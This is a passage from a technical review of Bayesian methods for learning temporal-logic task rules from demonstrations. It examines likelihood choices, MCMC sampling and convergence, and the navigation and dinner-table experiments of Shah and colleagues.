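The difference is small for three objects but grows quickly with more, because each implied order has its own clause. A chain of eight objects has 28 order clauses, so each demonstration multiplies its likelihood by 2²⁸, about 268 million. The chain narrows the possible orders from 8! = 40,320 to one, so the factor under the size principle would be 40,320. The actual factor is more than 6,600 times that, and this excess compounds with each demonstration.

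The likelihood can also be too high for branching orders. A forest that puts the large plate before seven other pieces has seven order clauses, which give a factor of 2⁷ = 128. The right factor is 8, because the large plate would come first in one out of eight random orders. This is probably another reason why the forest prior produced unnecessary order rules.

Counting only the neighbouring pairs in a chain would give too low a score, since the seven clauses for a chain of eight would give 128 instead of 40,320. For chain sets and forests, the exact count is easy to compute. Each object gets a number equal to 1 plus the number of objects that must come after it, and the product of these numbers is the factor by which the rules narrow the possible orders. For the chain of eight this is 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320, and for the large plate it is 8 × 1 × … × 1 = 8. A score based on this product would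 still need no knowledge of the domain.

The templates also cause double counting. An order clause already implies the completion of its first object, so a formula with "no bowl until the plate" permits the same performances with or without the completion clause for the plate. By the size principle, the two versions should have equal likelihoods. Under the complexity-based likelihood, the longer version scores twice as high for each demonstration, or about 1,000 times as high after ten. This does little harm to a robot, because the two formulas mean the same thing. It raises the similarity score, which counts matching clauses, because the reference specification includes both clauses.

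The conditional clauses cause a worse error. A dinner without dessert is no evidence for the dessert-spoon rule, but it still doubles the score of a formula with the spoon clause, because the clause counts as satisfied. The prior already favours including the clause by 4 to 1 (0.8 to 0.2). Ten dinners without dessert would raise the odds to about 4,000 to 1, and the robot would be almost certain of the rule without having seen dessert served. Counting only the clauses whose conditions hold in the demonstration would avoid this error.

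For some clauses, the probability of being satisfied by chance is also far from one half. Random arm movements would hardly ever put a plate in its place, so a demonstration that does so is much stronger evidence of a goal than a factor of 2 implies. Random movements might avoid a small centrepiece in the corner of a large table nine times out of ten, so the factor for avoiding it should be only about 1.1. In the table-setting experiment, there was little to learn except the order, so this probably mattered less than the double counting of orders.

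### The likelihood with a model of chance

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) derives a likelihood that accounts for how easily each rule comes true by chance. An agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random satisfies the formula φ with probability φ̃, and the demonstrator satisfies it with a higher probability, φ̄. Many patterns of behaviour would have the demonstrator's success rate, so the derivation uses the one with maximum entropy, which assumes nothing about the demonstrator beyond that rate and the way the world works.

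The result is simple. The probability of a demonstration is the probability that the random agent would produce it, multiplied by

- φ̄/φ̃ if the demonstration satisfies the formula
- (1 − φ̄)/(1 − φ̃) if the demonstration breaks it

The random agent's probability of producing the demonstrations is the same for all formulas, so it cancels when formulas are compared. A satisfied rule therefore scores higher the harder it is to satisfy by accident. This is the size principle, where a rule's "size" is the probability of satisfying it by chance.

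In 2023, Shah and colleagues pointed out that their score is a special case. If the demonstrator is nearly perfect, φ̄ is close to 1. If each of the N clauses comes true half the time, independently of the others, φ̃ is 1/2ᴺ, and the ratio of φ̄ to φ̃ is about 2ᴺ. This justifies the complexity-based likelihood better than Laplace's argument does, but it assumes that the clauses are independent and each true half the time, so the objections about overlapping and conditional clauses still apply.

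The correspondence also suggests that ε should have been roughly the demonstrator's failure rate, 1 − φ̄. For a formula with more than a few clauses, 1 − φ̃ is close to 1, so the score of a broken demonstration is close to that rate. The logarithmic reading of ε, 2⁻²⁸, would mean that the demonstrator fails about once in 268 million demonstrations. A value of 19.4 cannot be a failure rate because it is greater than 1.

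The woman gave four demonstrations, three in her usual order and one that starts with the fork. The table shows the posterior after all four for several ways of scoring the violation, each using the coin-toss value 1/2ᴺ for chance.

| Score for a broken demonstration | Full order | Plate before bowl only |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 19.4, as printed | 91% | 2% |
| ε = 2⁻²⁸, the logarithmic reading | below 0.001% | 93% |
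| ε = 0.01, a failure rate of 1 in 100 | 2% | 91% |
| Failure rate estimated separately for each formula | 19% | 75% |

The last row follows Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who estimate φ̄ for each formula as the share of demonstrations that satisfy it. Three of the four demonstrations satisfy the full order, so it remains plausible that the person follows this rule but breaks it a quarter of the time. The woman's real rules rank first in every row except the first, which suggests that with a few demonstrations the exact value matters little, as long as it is well below 1.

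The choice matters again with more demonstrations. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the full order needs only six demonstrations in the usual order to make up for one exception, compared with 17 under the logarithmic reading. A learner that allows for mistakes will therefore treat a habit with a few exceptions as a rule with a few mistakes, and it cannot distinguish the two using the demonstrations alone.

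The drawback of the maximum-entropy likelihood is that the program needs φ̃ for every formula it considers. Computing φ̃ exactly requires a model of what each action does, and it belongs to a class of counting problems with no known method that is always fast. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the approach in a small grid world. The robot started with the rules that it must reach a charging tile and avoid lava, and it had to learn from five demonstrations that after stepping in water it must dry off before charging.

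The program found the right rule among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. A stricter formula is never easier to satisfy by chance, so when two nested formulas fit the same demonstrations, the program always chooses the stricter one and needn't compute φ̃ for the looser one. This reduced the computations to 172, which took an average of 0.4 seconds each.

There is no such list of actions for setting a dinner table. Someone would have to define what it means for a person to move their arms at random, then simulate that often enough to see a plate land in the right place by accident. The best defence of the complexity-based likelihood is that the more accurate alternative needs information that a robot watching a person usually lacks. This defence does not cover errors that can be corrected without that information, such as the extra credit for implied orders.

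*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) developed the approach further for settings where actions have uncertain outcomes. It represents the possible courses of events as a decision diagram, which was often much smaller than the full model in a few toy examples. It does not specify which formulas a program should evaluate or how to set their prior probabilities. The 2018 model specifies both, though its likelihood is much cruder.

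### Preferring short formulas

The size principle makes a learner prefer the longest conjunction that fits the demonstrations. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) also learn from successful demonstrations alone, but they look for the shortest formula. They assume that people do not waste effort, which keeps the search from ending at a trivial formula that accepts everything.

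Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstrator obeys the rules while minimising some cost, such as path length, and comes within a known factor of the lowest possible cost. Their program proposes a short formula that fits the demonstrations, then looks for a trajectory that satisfies the formula at a cost well below the demonstrator's. If it finds one, the formula must be missing something, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken the lower-cost route. The program adds that trajectory to its data as a made-up failure and tries again, allowing a longer formula only when none of the current length fits. Chou and colleagues prove that this method finds the shortest formula that explains the demonstrations, under assumptions that include a perfect planner for the lower-cost trajectories.

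One test shows how the length of a route can reveal the order of a task's steps. A simulated robot had to fetch a mug, go to the coffee machine and then go to a goal. On one floor plan, the shortest route passed the coffee machine before the goal anyway. From that demonstration, the program inferred that the mug comes before the coffee machine, but the demonstration gave no evidence that the coffee machine had to come before the goal. On a second floor plan, the demonstrator made a detour to visit the coffee machine before the goal. With both demonstrations, the program recovered the complete rule.

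In a second test, a robot arm learnt to prepare a drink from two demonstrations recorded by a person in virtual reality. The program allowed each demonstration to have a cost up to 70% higher than that of the best possible trajectory. Both demonstrations passed through a region that was irrelevant to the task, and the learnt formula correctly left it out. Chou and colleagues say this happened because the search had not yet allowed a formula long enough to mention the region, and because passing through it did not increase the trajectory's cost. The complexity-based likelihood would have doubled the score of a formula that required visiting the region, once for each demonstration.

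The woman's fork would not be a problem for this method either, as long as placing it last takes no more effort than placing it first. But the method also leaves out a real ordering rule if following it takes no extra effort. If she had been told to put the fork last, and doing so was no harder, the method would miss the rule however often she set the table, whereas the size principle would find it after three demonstrations. Chou and colleagues' method also needs a model of how the robot moves and at least the general form of the demonstrator's cost function, neither of which the 2018 model requires.

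## Sampling the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo

A formula's posterior probability is its score, P(φ) · P(D | φ), divided by the sum of all formulas' scores. For the dinner table with the chain-set prior, that sum has about 202 million terms, and computing each term requires checking a formula against every demonstration. In the 2018 experiments, 10,000 samples took about 90 minutes with 50 demonstrations. At that rate, the full sum would take more than three years.

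Shah and colleagues instead approximated the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the formulas that, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of visits to each formula is then an estimate of that probability.

### Propose, compare, accept or reject

The standard recipe for such a walk is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. It starts from some formula φ and repeats three steps:

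1. Propose another formula φ′, drawn from a distribution q(φ′ | φ) that the programmer chooses.
2. Compute the acceptance probability, A = min(1, [P(φ′) · P(D | φ′) · q(φ | φ′)] / [P(φ) · P(D | φ) · q(φ′ | φ)]).
3. Move to φ′ with probability A, and otherwise stay at φ. Either way, count one visit to the formula where the walk now stands.

The acceptance probability depends only on the ratio of two scores, so the sum over all candidates cancels. The two q terms correct for proposals that favour some formulas over others. Without them, the chain would visit frequently proposed formulas too often.

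Shah and colleagues (2023) illustrate the algorithm with a task of two subtasks, here placing a plate and placing a fork. There are two acceptable demonstrations, one with the plate placed first and one with the fork placed first. Each proposal is a new formula drawn from the chain-set prior. The table gives three of the 12 possible formulas, with a violation weight of ε = 0.01.

| Formula | Prior | Likelihood of both demonstrations |
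|---|---|---|
| F *plate* | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.048 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| F *plate* ∧ F *fork* | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.192 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| F *plate* ∧ F *fork* ∧ (¬*fork* U *plate*) | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.224 | 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 |

The acceptance rule that Shah and colleagues print for this example is min(1, P(φ′ | D) / P(φ | D)), the ratio of the posteriors. That is correct when the program is as likely to propose φ′ from φ as φ from φ′. It is wrong for proposals from the prior, where q(φ′ | φ) = P(φ′) and q(φ | φ′) = P(φ). Putting these into the general formula cancels both priors and leaves

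A = min(1, P(D | φ′) / P(D | φ)).

The prior already determines how often the program proposes each formula. The printed rule applies the prior a second time, so in the long run the program would visit each formula in proportion to P(φ)² · P(D | φ).

Suppose the walk is at F *plate* and the program proposes F *plate* ∧ F *fork*. The likelihood ratio is 16/4 = 4, so A is 1 and the walk moves. Next the program proposes the formula that also requires the plate before the fork. The ratio is 0.08/16 = 0.005. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.37, and rejects the proposal. The walk stays at F *plate* ∧ F *fork*, which counts as another visit to that formula.

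The printed rule gives the wrong acceptance probability for moves to formulas with a lower prior. For the move from F *plate* ∧ F *fork* back to F *plate*, the correct probability is 4/16 = 0.25, but the printed rule gives 0.0625. Over all 12 formulas, the true posterior probability of F *plate* ∧ F *fork* is 87%, but a walk that followed the printed rule would converge to 96%.

At least in this example, Shah and colleagues evidently assumed a small violation weight ε. They say that the walk is very likely to reject the order rule here. The likelihood ratio for that move is ε/2, so this is true only if ε is well below 2. However, the printed expression for ε gives 8.3 for a task of this size, and with that value the walk would always accept the move.

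### What WebPPL does

The error in the acceptance rule probably did not affect the experiments, because Shah and colleagues used the sampler built into WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. In such a language, the user writes a program that makes random choices and scores the outcome, and built-in algorithms do the inference. Here the program draws a formula from the prior and scores it by the likelihood.

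The sampler drew 10,000 samples, with 100 discarded as burn-in because the early part of the walk depends on its starting point. The result is a list of distinct formulas with the share of visits each received. The formula with the largest share serves as the best estimate of the task's rules.

The *Methods* page of WebPPL's documentation gives single-site Metropolis-Hastings as the default for MCMC. Samplers of this type change one random variable, then rerun the program and reuse the earlier values of the others (Tolpin, van de Meent and colleagues, 2015). A proposal is therefore a small change to the current formula, whereas in the 2023 example it is a new formula.

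The results suggest that the experiments used small changes rather than fresh draws from the prior. The reference specification for the dinner table has a prior probability of about 1 in 350,000, so 10,000 fresh draws would have only a 3% chance of including it. Yet with the chain-set prior, the 2018 model identified that formula in every dinner-table test.

On the woman's table, the chain-set prior makes one random choice for each "always" or completion clause, several for the shuffle, and one for each possible cut in the row. Suppose that she has set the table three times in her usual order and the walk is at the row plate, bowl | fork, which stands for her real rules. WebPPL picks the cut between the bowl and the fork and redraws it. With probability 0.7 the cut disappears, which makes the full order compulsory. Each demonstration favours the full order by 4 to 1, so the likelihood ratio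 is 4³ = 64 and the walk accepts. A proposal in the opposite direction has an acceptance probability of 1/64. The prior cancels here too, because the new value of the cut comes from the prior. (Under the forest prior, one redraw can change the number of later choices and their odds, and the acceptance rule then needs further correction terms.)

WebPPL counts a rejected proposal as a sample and by default takes no extra steps between samples, so ten thousand samples represent only about ten thousand proposals. For eight objects and one hazard, the chain-set program makes about 24 random choices. With the default setting, WebPPL would redraw each of them about 400 times in the whole run, and about four times during burn-in. That should be enough for the completion clauses, which depend little on one another, but the order rules are harder to sample.

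### How the walk can get stuck

Every violated formula scores ε, however close it is to the correct one. With the single-chain prior and eight objects that the demonstrator always places in the same order, only one of the 40,320 possible orders fits. All the others score equally badly, including those with only two neighbouring objects swapped, so the likelihood does not guide the walk towards the right order. Ten thousand orders picked at random would have a 22% chance of including it. This was not a problem in the first navigation test of 2018, which had four places to visit and therefore only 24 possible orders.

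The chain-set and forest priors are easier to search because they include formulas with few order rules, and the walk can add rules gradually. Shah and colleagues mention good connections between formulas as an advantage of their priors. But moving between some good formulas still requires changing several choices at once.

Suppose that the woman adds a small plate, and her rules now require the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. She always starts with the large plate and puts the fork down at any point after it. Two formulas fit everything she does:

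- The row large plate, fork | small plate, bowl has two order rules, one for each pair.
- The row large plate, small plate, bowl | fork has three order rules, and they are her real ones.

The real rules score higher than the two pairs by a factor of 2 for each demonstration, but to reach them from the two pairs the walk needs two redraws, one to remove the middle cut and one to add the other cut. If it removes the middle cut first, all four pieces have a compulsory order, which most of the demonstrations break. If it adds the other cut first, only one order rule is left, and the likelihood halves for each demonstration. The chance of accepting that step therefore falls as demonstrations are added, from one in 32 with five demonstrations to about one in a billion with 30, so a walk that reaches the two pairs early will still be there after 10,000 samples.

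Davis (2020), in *Enumerate vs. MCMC in Infer*, a thread on WebPPL's mailing list, compared MCMC with exact enumeration on a model with four possible answers. Enumeration gave the answers probabilities of about 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05, but MCMC put all the probability on one answer, which changed from run to run. Raising the number of samples to 100,000 did not help. According to a reply, the likely cause was that the model's random choices were strongly correlated, so changing one at a time almost never produced an acceptable proposal. *Inference Algorithms*, a set of course notes on WebPPL, gives a similar warning about correlated parameters.

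Shah and colleagues found that under the complexity-based likelihood, the posterior contained fewer distinct formulas as the number of demonstrations grew. The size principle predicts this narrowing, but a Markov chain stuck at the first good formula it found would also produce it.

### Checking convergence

The 2018 paper reports no convergence checks, such as a comparison of several walks, an acceptance rate or an effective sample size. Shah and colleagues consider it an advantage that MCMC's running time is fixed in advance. This is useful in comparison with TempLogIn, but it does not guarantee that the walk has converged when it stops.

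The experiments provide some indirect evidence. The walk often ended at the reference specification, so it could find good formulas. This is weaker evidence that the other probabilities are accurate, and a robot that plans with the whole posterior needs those to be accurate too.

The simplest check is to run several walks from different random starts. If one ends at the two pairs and another at the real rules, at least one has not converged. Agreement between the walks is weaker evidence of convergence, since they may all miss the same formula. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024), which samples orders of precedence among medieval bishops, reports two other standard checks. It plots the path of the walk and gives effective sample sizes, which estimate how many independent draws would give as much information as the correlated visits.

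Comparing the score of the reference specification with that of the formula the walk returned would also have helped to explain the superfluous fork rule in the dinner-table test. A higher score for the reference specification would have meant that the search had failed, while a lower score would have meant that the problem was in the likelihood or in ε.

For small tasks, enumerating every candidate formula gives the exact posterior. The woman's original table has 2⁴ × 13 = 208 candidate formulas under the chain-set prior, and WebPPL has a built-in method for enumerating them. The first navigation test had five threats and four places to visit, which gives 2⁹ × 24 = 12,288 formulas under the single-chain prior. Scoring all of them would have taken little more work than drawing 10,000 samples.

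Even the dinner table is within reach of a purpose-built program. Its formulas all draw on the same 65 clauses: one about the centrepiece, eight completions and 56 ordered pairs. The program could check each clause once against each of the 71 demonstrations and store the 4,615 answers. After that, scoring a formula only takes look-ups. The prior is simple as well. If n objects form k chains, counting an object on its own as a chain, the probability of that set of chains is

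(k!/n!) × 0.3ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Evaluating all 202 million formulas would take about 14 billion look-ups, which a fast compiled program could do in minutes. The three-year estimate applies to a program that re-evaluates each formula on the full recordings. With ten objects there are about 120 billion formulas, so sampling becomes attractive again.

With the stored answers, the program could also compute the exact score of every formula that the walk has visited and use those scores in place of the visit counts. This would remove the random error in the relative probabilities of the visited formulas, but not the error from formulas that the walk never reached.

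### Newer samplers

Better proposals can improve the walk. *Language and Experience* (2025) infers the rules of simple video games, where five objects allow more than 10²⁰ possible theories. Its sampler keeps many candidate theories, copies the better ones and then changes them by Metropolis steps. A language model steers the proposals towards rules that match another player's advice, which makes the search converge faster. For the table, a hint such as "the bowl sits on the plate" could steer the proposals in the same way. As long as the acceptance rule includes the q terms, such hints change the speed of the search but not the posterior.

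Keeping many candidates also helps when the likelihood is sharply peaked. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) applies Metropolis-Hastings to hypotheses written in ordinary language. As the hypotheses improve, the sampler accepts fewer proposals and can stagnate at a local optimum. A second version therefore reweights the candidates by how well they fit the data, starting with nearly equal weights and gradually sharpening them. The paper calls this scheme pragmatic because the weights do not follow the formal rules for such samplers. The reply to Davis suggested trying sequential Monte Carlo, a standard sampler of this family that is available in WebPPL.

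The most detailed measurements come from the related problem of inferring which steps of a task must precede which, without LTL. They are relevant here because the order rules are the hardest part of the 2018 posterior to sample. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) infers such orders from records of AI agents setting up cloud services. It gives each step a list of numbers, and one step must precede another if each of its numbers is larger than the corresponding number in the other's list. With long enough lists, this can express any loop-free order, including the battery and circuit board example, which chains and forests cannot represent.

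Their likelihood also gives partial credit because it scores a recording step by step. A step that comes too early multiplies the score by one small factor and leaves the other factors unchanged. They ran a million iterations for each cloud task, 100 times as many as Shah and colleagues, and discarded the first half. The cloud tasks had between 5 and 12 steps.

In a follow-up, *A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by replacing the yes-or-no question of whether one step precedes another with a score that varies smoothly between 0 and 1. The sampler can then use the slope of the posterior to choose which way to move. They also tried variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by optimisation. The table shows averages over 12 test cases from the cloud tasks. Precision is the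 share of inferred order rules that are correct, and recall is the share of correct rules that the method found.

| Method | Seconds | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC with yes-or-no precedence | 1,455 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MCMC guided by slopes | 291 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Variational, Gaussian | 54 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Variational, more flexible | 99 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

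The slope-guided walk is five times as fast as the original and almost as accurate. The Gaussian method is 27 times as fast but adds more unnecessary rules. These scores compare one inferred order with a reference, so they do not test whether the probabilities are right. To test the probabilities, Li and colleagues compared both methods with the yes-or-no sampler on 68 medieval witness lists. The slope-guided walk took 27 minutes instead of 70, and its probabilities differed from the sampler's by 0.049 on average. The Gaussian method took 5.5 minutes, and its probabilities differed by 0.068. This comparison is possible only where the yes-or-no sampler can finish, and memory limited the new methods to about 100 items.

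Neither paper samples LTL formulas. Recent work on LTL itself includes exact solvers such as that of Fahim and colleagues, which returns only a single formula. A combined method could sample the orders with the new techniques and treat the "always" and completion clauses as independent Bernoulli variables. It would also need a likelihood that varies smoothly, unlike the count of satisfied clauses.

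A better sampler cannot make up for demonstrations that never vary. In the cloud tasks of *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, the F1 score was 0.33 when the demonstrations included 60% of the freely ordered pairs in both orders, and 0.87 when they included 90%. At 90%, changing the assumed error rate tenfold changed the score by less than 0.02.

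## The first tests: a navigation world and 71 table settings

Shah and colleagues tested the model on two tasks. In one, a simulated agent visited places on a flat map. In the other, people set a dinner table. For each task, the researchers supplied a formula that counted as correct (the reference specification) and measured how closely the inferred formulas matched it.

### The similarity score

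The score treats a formula as a set of clauses. If A is the set of clauses in the reference specification and B is the set in the inferred formula, the similarity score is

L = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of clauses that the two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical formulas score 1, and formulas with no clause in common score 0.

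The real rules for the woman's table have five clauses. The formula with the full order has those five and two more, so it scores 5/7 ≈ 0.71. The formula with no order rule has four of the five, so it scores 4/5 = 0.80. It scores higher even though a robot following it could set the table wrongly, by putting the bowl down before the plate. The formula with the full order only adds the woman's habit with the fork, so a robot following it would still set the table correctly.

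To score a whole posterior, Shah and colleagues average L over all formulas, weighting each by its posterior probability. An average of 0.92 could mean that every formula in the posterior contains one small mistake, or that the correct formula has 68% of the probability and a formula that scores 0.75 has the other 32%.

They also report the highest score among the five most probable formulas. This shows whether a good formula is among the five, but a robot could not identify it without the reference specification. Finally, they sort the inferred order rules into three groups: "correct" rules appear in the reference, "incorrect" rules reverse a rule in the reference, and all others are "extra".

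### The navigation world

The simulated agent moves around a plane with waypoints to visit and threats to avoid. The waypoints are fixed, but the simulation places five threats at random before each demonstration. If a threat lands too close to a waypoint, the waypoint is inaccessible, so its condition π is false and the agent may skip it. The agent is a program that follows the reference specification, so every demonstration is correct.

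The three scenarios differed in how much of the order was compulsory. The table shows the number of clauses in each reference specification, assuming the agent had to avoid all five threats. It also includes the dinner table for comparison. The last column gives the score of a formula that has every clause except the order rules.

| Test | Always | Completion | Order | Total | Score without order rules |
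|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: waypoints 1, 2, 3, 4 in that order | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Scenario 2: 1, 3, 5 in that order, 2 and 4 at any time | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 0.77 |
| Scenario 3: five waypoints in any order | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Dinner table | 1 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 0.75 |

Shah and colleagues used Scenario 1 to compare the two likelihoods, both with the single-chain prior. The complexity-based likelihood was better at recovering the complete formula, and its posterior narrowed to fewer formulas with more demonstrations. The posterior from the complexity-independent likelihood did not narrow. According to Shah and colleagues, this likelihood gave too much probability to simple, uninformative formulas that had a high prior probability.

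The published settings suggest a slightly different explanation. Under the single-chain prior, every formula contains a complete order. Once the demonstrations determine that order, only the nine clauses about threats and waypoints remain in doubt. The prior includes each with probability 0.8, so here it favours long formulas over simple ones. All nine clauses fit every demonstration, so the complexity-independent likelihood leaves each clause's probability at 0.8 however many demonstrations there are. The average similarity would be (6 + 9 × 0.8)/15 = 0.88. The reference specification would be the most probable formula, but with a probability of only 0.8⁹ ≈ 13%.

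With the complexity-based likelihood, the odds in favour of each of the nine clauses start at 4 to 1 and double with every demonstration. After five demonstrations they are 128 to 1, and the average similarity is above 0.99. In this test, the choice between the two likelihoods therefore mostly affects the confidence of the inference.

Scenario 1 was also an easy test of the size principle. Its reference specification contains every available clause about threats and waypoints, and a complete order. No formula in the search space is stricter, so a learner that prefers strict formulas cannot choose one that is too strict.

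### Chain sets against forests

In 2023, Shah and colleagues also reported results for Scenario 1 with the chain-set and forest priors. Inference with the forest prior came closer to the reference specification when there were few demonstrations. Inference with the chain-set prior recovered the specification exactly when there were more, but the forest prior's results still missed some correct order rules after 30 demonstrations.

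They attribute the forest prior's early lead to a preference for long chains. That preference can't explain the later failure, because the correct order was the longest possible chain. The prior as printed can't explain it either. The only forest with five order rules that fits the demonstrations puts waypoint 1 first and 2 second, and lets 3 and 4 follow in either order. Its prior probability is 10 times that of the full chain, but the full chain has one more clause, which makes the 30 demonstrations about a billion (2³⁰) times as likely.

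An exact calculation would therefore give the reference specification almost all of the posterior probability. Unless the code differed from the published model, the sampler must have failed to find it. Forests are harder to search because one redraw can change the later choices.

Under both priors, with 10 or more demonstrations, the reference specification was among the five most probable formulas in Scenario 2 and was the most probable in Scenario 3. The forest prior's posterior contained more extra order rules in Scenario 3, even though its most probable formula had none.

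About 10 demonstrations were enough because few incorrect ordering rules would fit that many by chance. Suppose the agent in Scenario 3 can reach all five waypoints and visits them in random order. There are 20 possible rules of the form "a before b", and each has a one in two chance of fitting any given demonstration. On average, 0.6 of these rules would fit all of the first five demonstrations by chance, and 0.02 would fit all of the first ten.

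The partial order in Scenario 2 is harder. Waypoint 1 has to come before 3 and 5, which puts it before waypoint 4 in three quarters of the acceptable orders. The false rule "1 before 4" therefore has about a 6% chance of fitting all ten demonstrations, as does "1 before 2". A forest can add either rule without losing a correct one, but a chain set cannot, because waypoint 4 would also need a fixed place relative to 3 and 5. The chance that some false rule fits all ten demonstrations and can be added to the correct ones is about 11% for forests and 0.2% for chain sets. This fits the suspicion that a forest's extra rules come more from the shapes it allows than from its probabilities.

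These calculations depend on the agent freely varying the order of its actions. A programmed agent can do this, but most people, like the woman who always puts the fork down last, do not.

### Running times and TempLogIn

On a desktop computer, the inference took an average of 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. This roughly proportional growth is expected, since the program checks each proposed formula against every demonstration.

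For comparison, Shah and colleagues ran TempLogIn, a control-engineering tool that searches for signal temporal logic formulas from short to long. With three clauses, it finished in 33 minutes, but the formulas it found expressed none of the behaviour in the three templates. The researchers stopped the five-clause and ten-clause runs after 24 hours, before either had finished. The reference specifications have at least ten clauses, so the only run that finished was limited to formulas much shorter than these.

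The comparison shows that this kind of exhaustive search is impractical for such tasks, but the two programs solved different problems. The Bayesian program received the important regions as propositions, along with templates that matched the reference specification, though it did not use the incorrect trajectories that TempLogIn needs. Texada also takes templates from the user and would have been a closer comparison, but Shah and colleagues did not test it.

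### Setting a dinner table

In the second task, six people set a table with up to eight pieces: a large dinner plate, a smaller appetiser plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a water glass and a mug. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece. The meal determined which pieces they had to place, but each piece always went in the same position, which was marked on the table.

A motion-capture system tracked every piece and both of the participant's wrists. A piece counted as placed when its position and rotation were within a set tolerance of the target. The proposition about the centrepiece became false if either wrist entered a region around it.

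The study produced 71 demonstrations. The 2023 article and a 2021 preprint by Shah and colleagues mention both eight and four arrangements of the table, while the 2018 poster gives four. Four is more plausible, since six people setting four arrangements three times each would make 72 demonstrations, one more than the study produced.

Shah and colleagues wrote the reference specification themselves. It has 12 clauses:

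- The wrists never enter the region around the centrepiece (1 clause).
- Each piece that the meal requires ends up in its place (8 clauses).
- The large plate comes before the small plate, the small plate before the bowl, and the large plate before the bowl (3 clauses).

The order rules come from the way the pieces stack. In some arrangements, the bowl sat on the small plate, which sat on the large plate. Anyone who put the bowl down first would have had to lift it again to get the plates underneath, so the participants would have placed these pieces from the bottom up whether or not they thought of that as a rule.

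The study can show that the program distinguishes a physical constraint from people's habits, given enough variation in those habits. But nobody asked the six participants what rules they were following, so the study can't show that the program recovers what a person has in mind. If all six had believed that cutlery goes down last, for example, that rule would still have counted as a mistake under the reference specification.

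Shah and colleagues ran the inference on random subsets of the 71 demonstrations, with the chain-set and forest priors. In 2018, they wrote that the chain-set prior led to the correct formula "in all cases". The 2021 preprint and the 2023 article claim only that the correct formula was among the five most probable in all cases.

The difference matters if a robot acts only on the most probable formula. The group later controlled a robot arm using a posterior from 30 of these demonstrations, in which the reference specification was in the support but ranked only fourth. That ranking is consistent with the later wording, but not with the earlier wording if it is read to mean that the correct formula always came first.

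### Fork before spoon

The forest prior added order rules that the task did not have. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Shah and colleagues checked the recordings and found that four demonstrations broke this rule.

The 67 demonstrations that fit this rule are probably weaker evidence of a habit than that number suggests. The clause also counts as satisfied when the meal needs no fork, or when it needs a fork but no spoon. If only one of the four arrangements had both pieces, about 18 demonstrations would have tested the rule, and 14 of them would have followed it. If people chose the order at random, at least 14 demonstrations would follow the rule in about one out of 65 sets of 18. This would not be remarkable for one of the 25 pairs that had no required order. The demonstrations are also not independent, since each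 participant contributed about 12 of them.

In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), two of the same researchers and a colleague acknowledge that learning from demonstrations alone can over-constrain a task. The size principle explains why the method would infer a rule from a habit present in every demonstration. It is harder to explain why the method inferred a rule from this habit, because four demonstrations contradicted it.

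The fork rule is excluded if the violation weight ε is read as a logarithmic penalty and included if its value is taken literally. The table gives the totals in bits, or doublings of the likelihood, assuming that all 71 demonstrations satisfy the reference. The reference then gains 12 × 71 = 852 bits. The longer formula gains 13 × 67 = 871 bits, plus or minus the contribution of the four demonstrations that violate it.

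| Violation weight ε | Reference (12 clauses) | With the fork rule (13 clauses) |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁴⁸, the published expression as a logarithmic penalty | 852 bits | 279 bits |
| 0.01, one mistake in 100 demonstrations | 852 bits | 844 bits |
| 103, the published expression taken literally | 852 bits | 898 bits |

Shah and colleagues do not report these totals, but they follow from their formulas and settings. With the literal value, the fork rule scores 46 bits higher, and the program would add any order rule that the prior allowed and that at most 11 of the 71 demonstrations broke.

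The literal value therefore explains the forest prior's result but not the chain-set prior's. The chain-set prior can also express the fork rule, by making the fork and the spoon a separate chain of two. Adding the rule divides the prior probability of the formula by about 2.6, a penalty of only 1.4 bits. With a lead of 46 bits, the fork rule should have been in the most probable formula under this prior too, but according to the 2018 paper, the chain-set prior found the correct formula.

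The published model cannot produce both results at any value of ε if the sampler finds the most probable formula each time. Under the printed forest prior, adding the fork rule divides the formula's prior probability by 10, which is a larger penalty than under the chain-set prior. Evidence strong enough to add the rule to a forest is therefore also strong enough to add it to a chain set.

Perhaps the sampler did not find the best-scoring formula. With the logarithmic penalty, it is hard to see how the walk could have stayed at the formula with the fork rule. A single redraw that gave the spoon its own tree would have removed the rule and improved the score by 573 bits, and the walk had thousands of chances to make it. With the literal value, it is easier to imagine that the search failed. The chain-set program can add the rule by removing one cut, but only if the fork is directly before the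 spoon in the shuffled row. If other pieces are between them, the walk has to rearrange the row first, and some of those changes would break up the chain of plates and bowl.

The later wording also allows that the most probable formula under the chain-set prior contained the fork rule too, and that the reference specification was further down the list of five. A converged walk would hardly ever visit a formula 40 bits less probable than the top one, but a walk that passed through the reference specification on its way to a longer formula could have visited it often enough to put it on the list.

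The code may also have used a different forest prior or ε from the published one, since the description of the forest prior doesn't match its printed settings.

### What "over 90% similarity" allows

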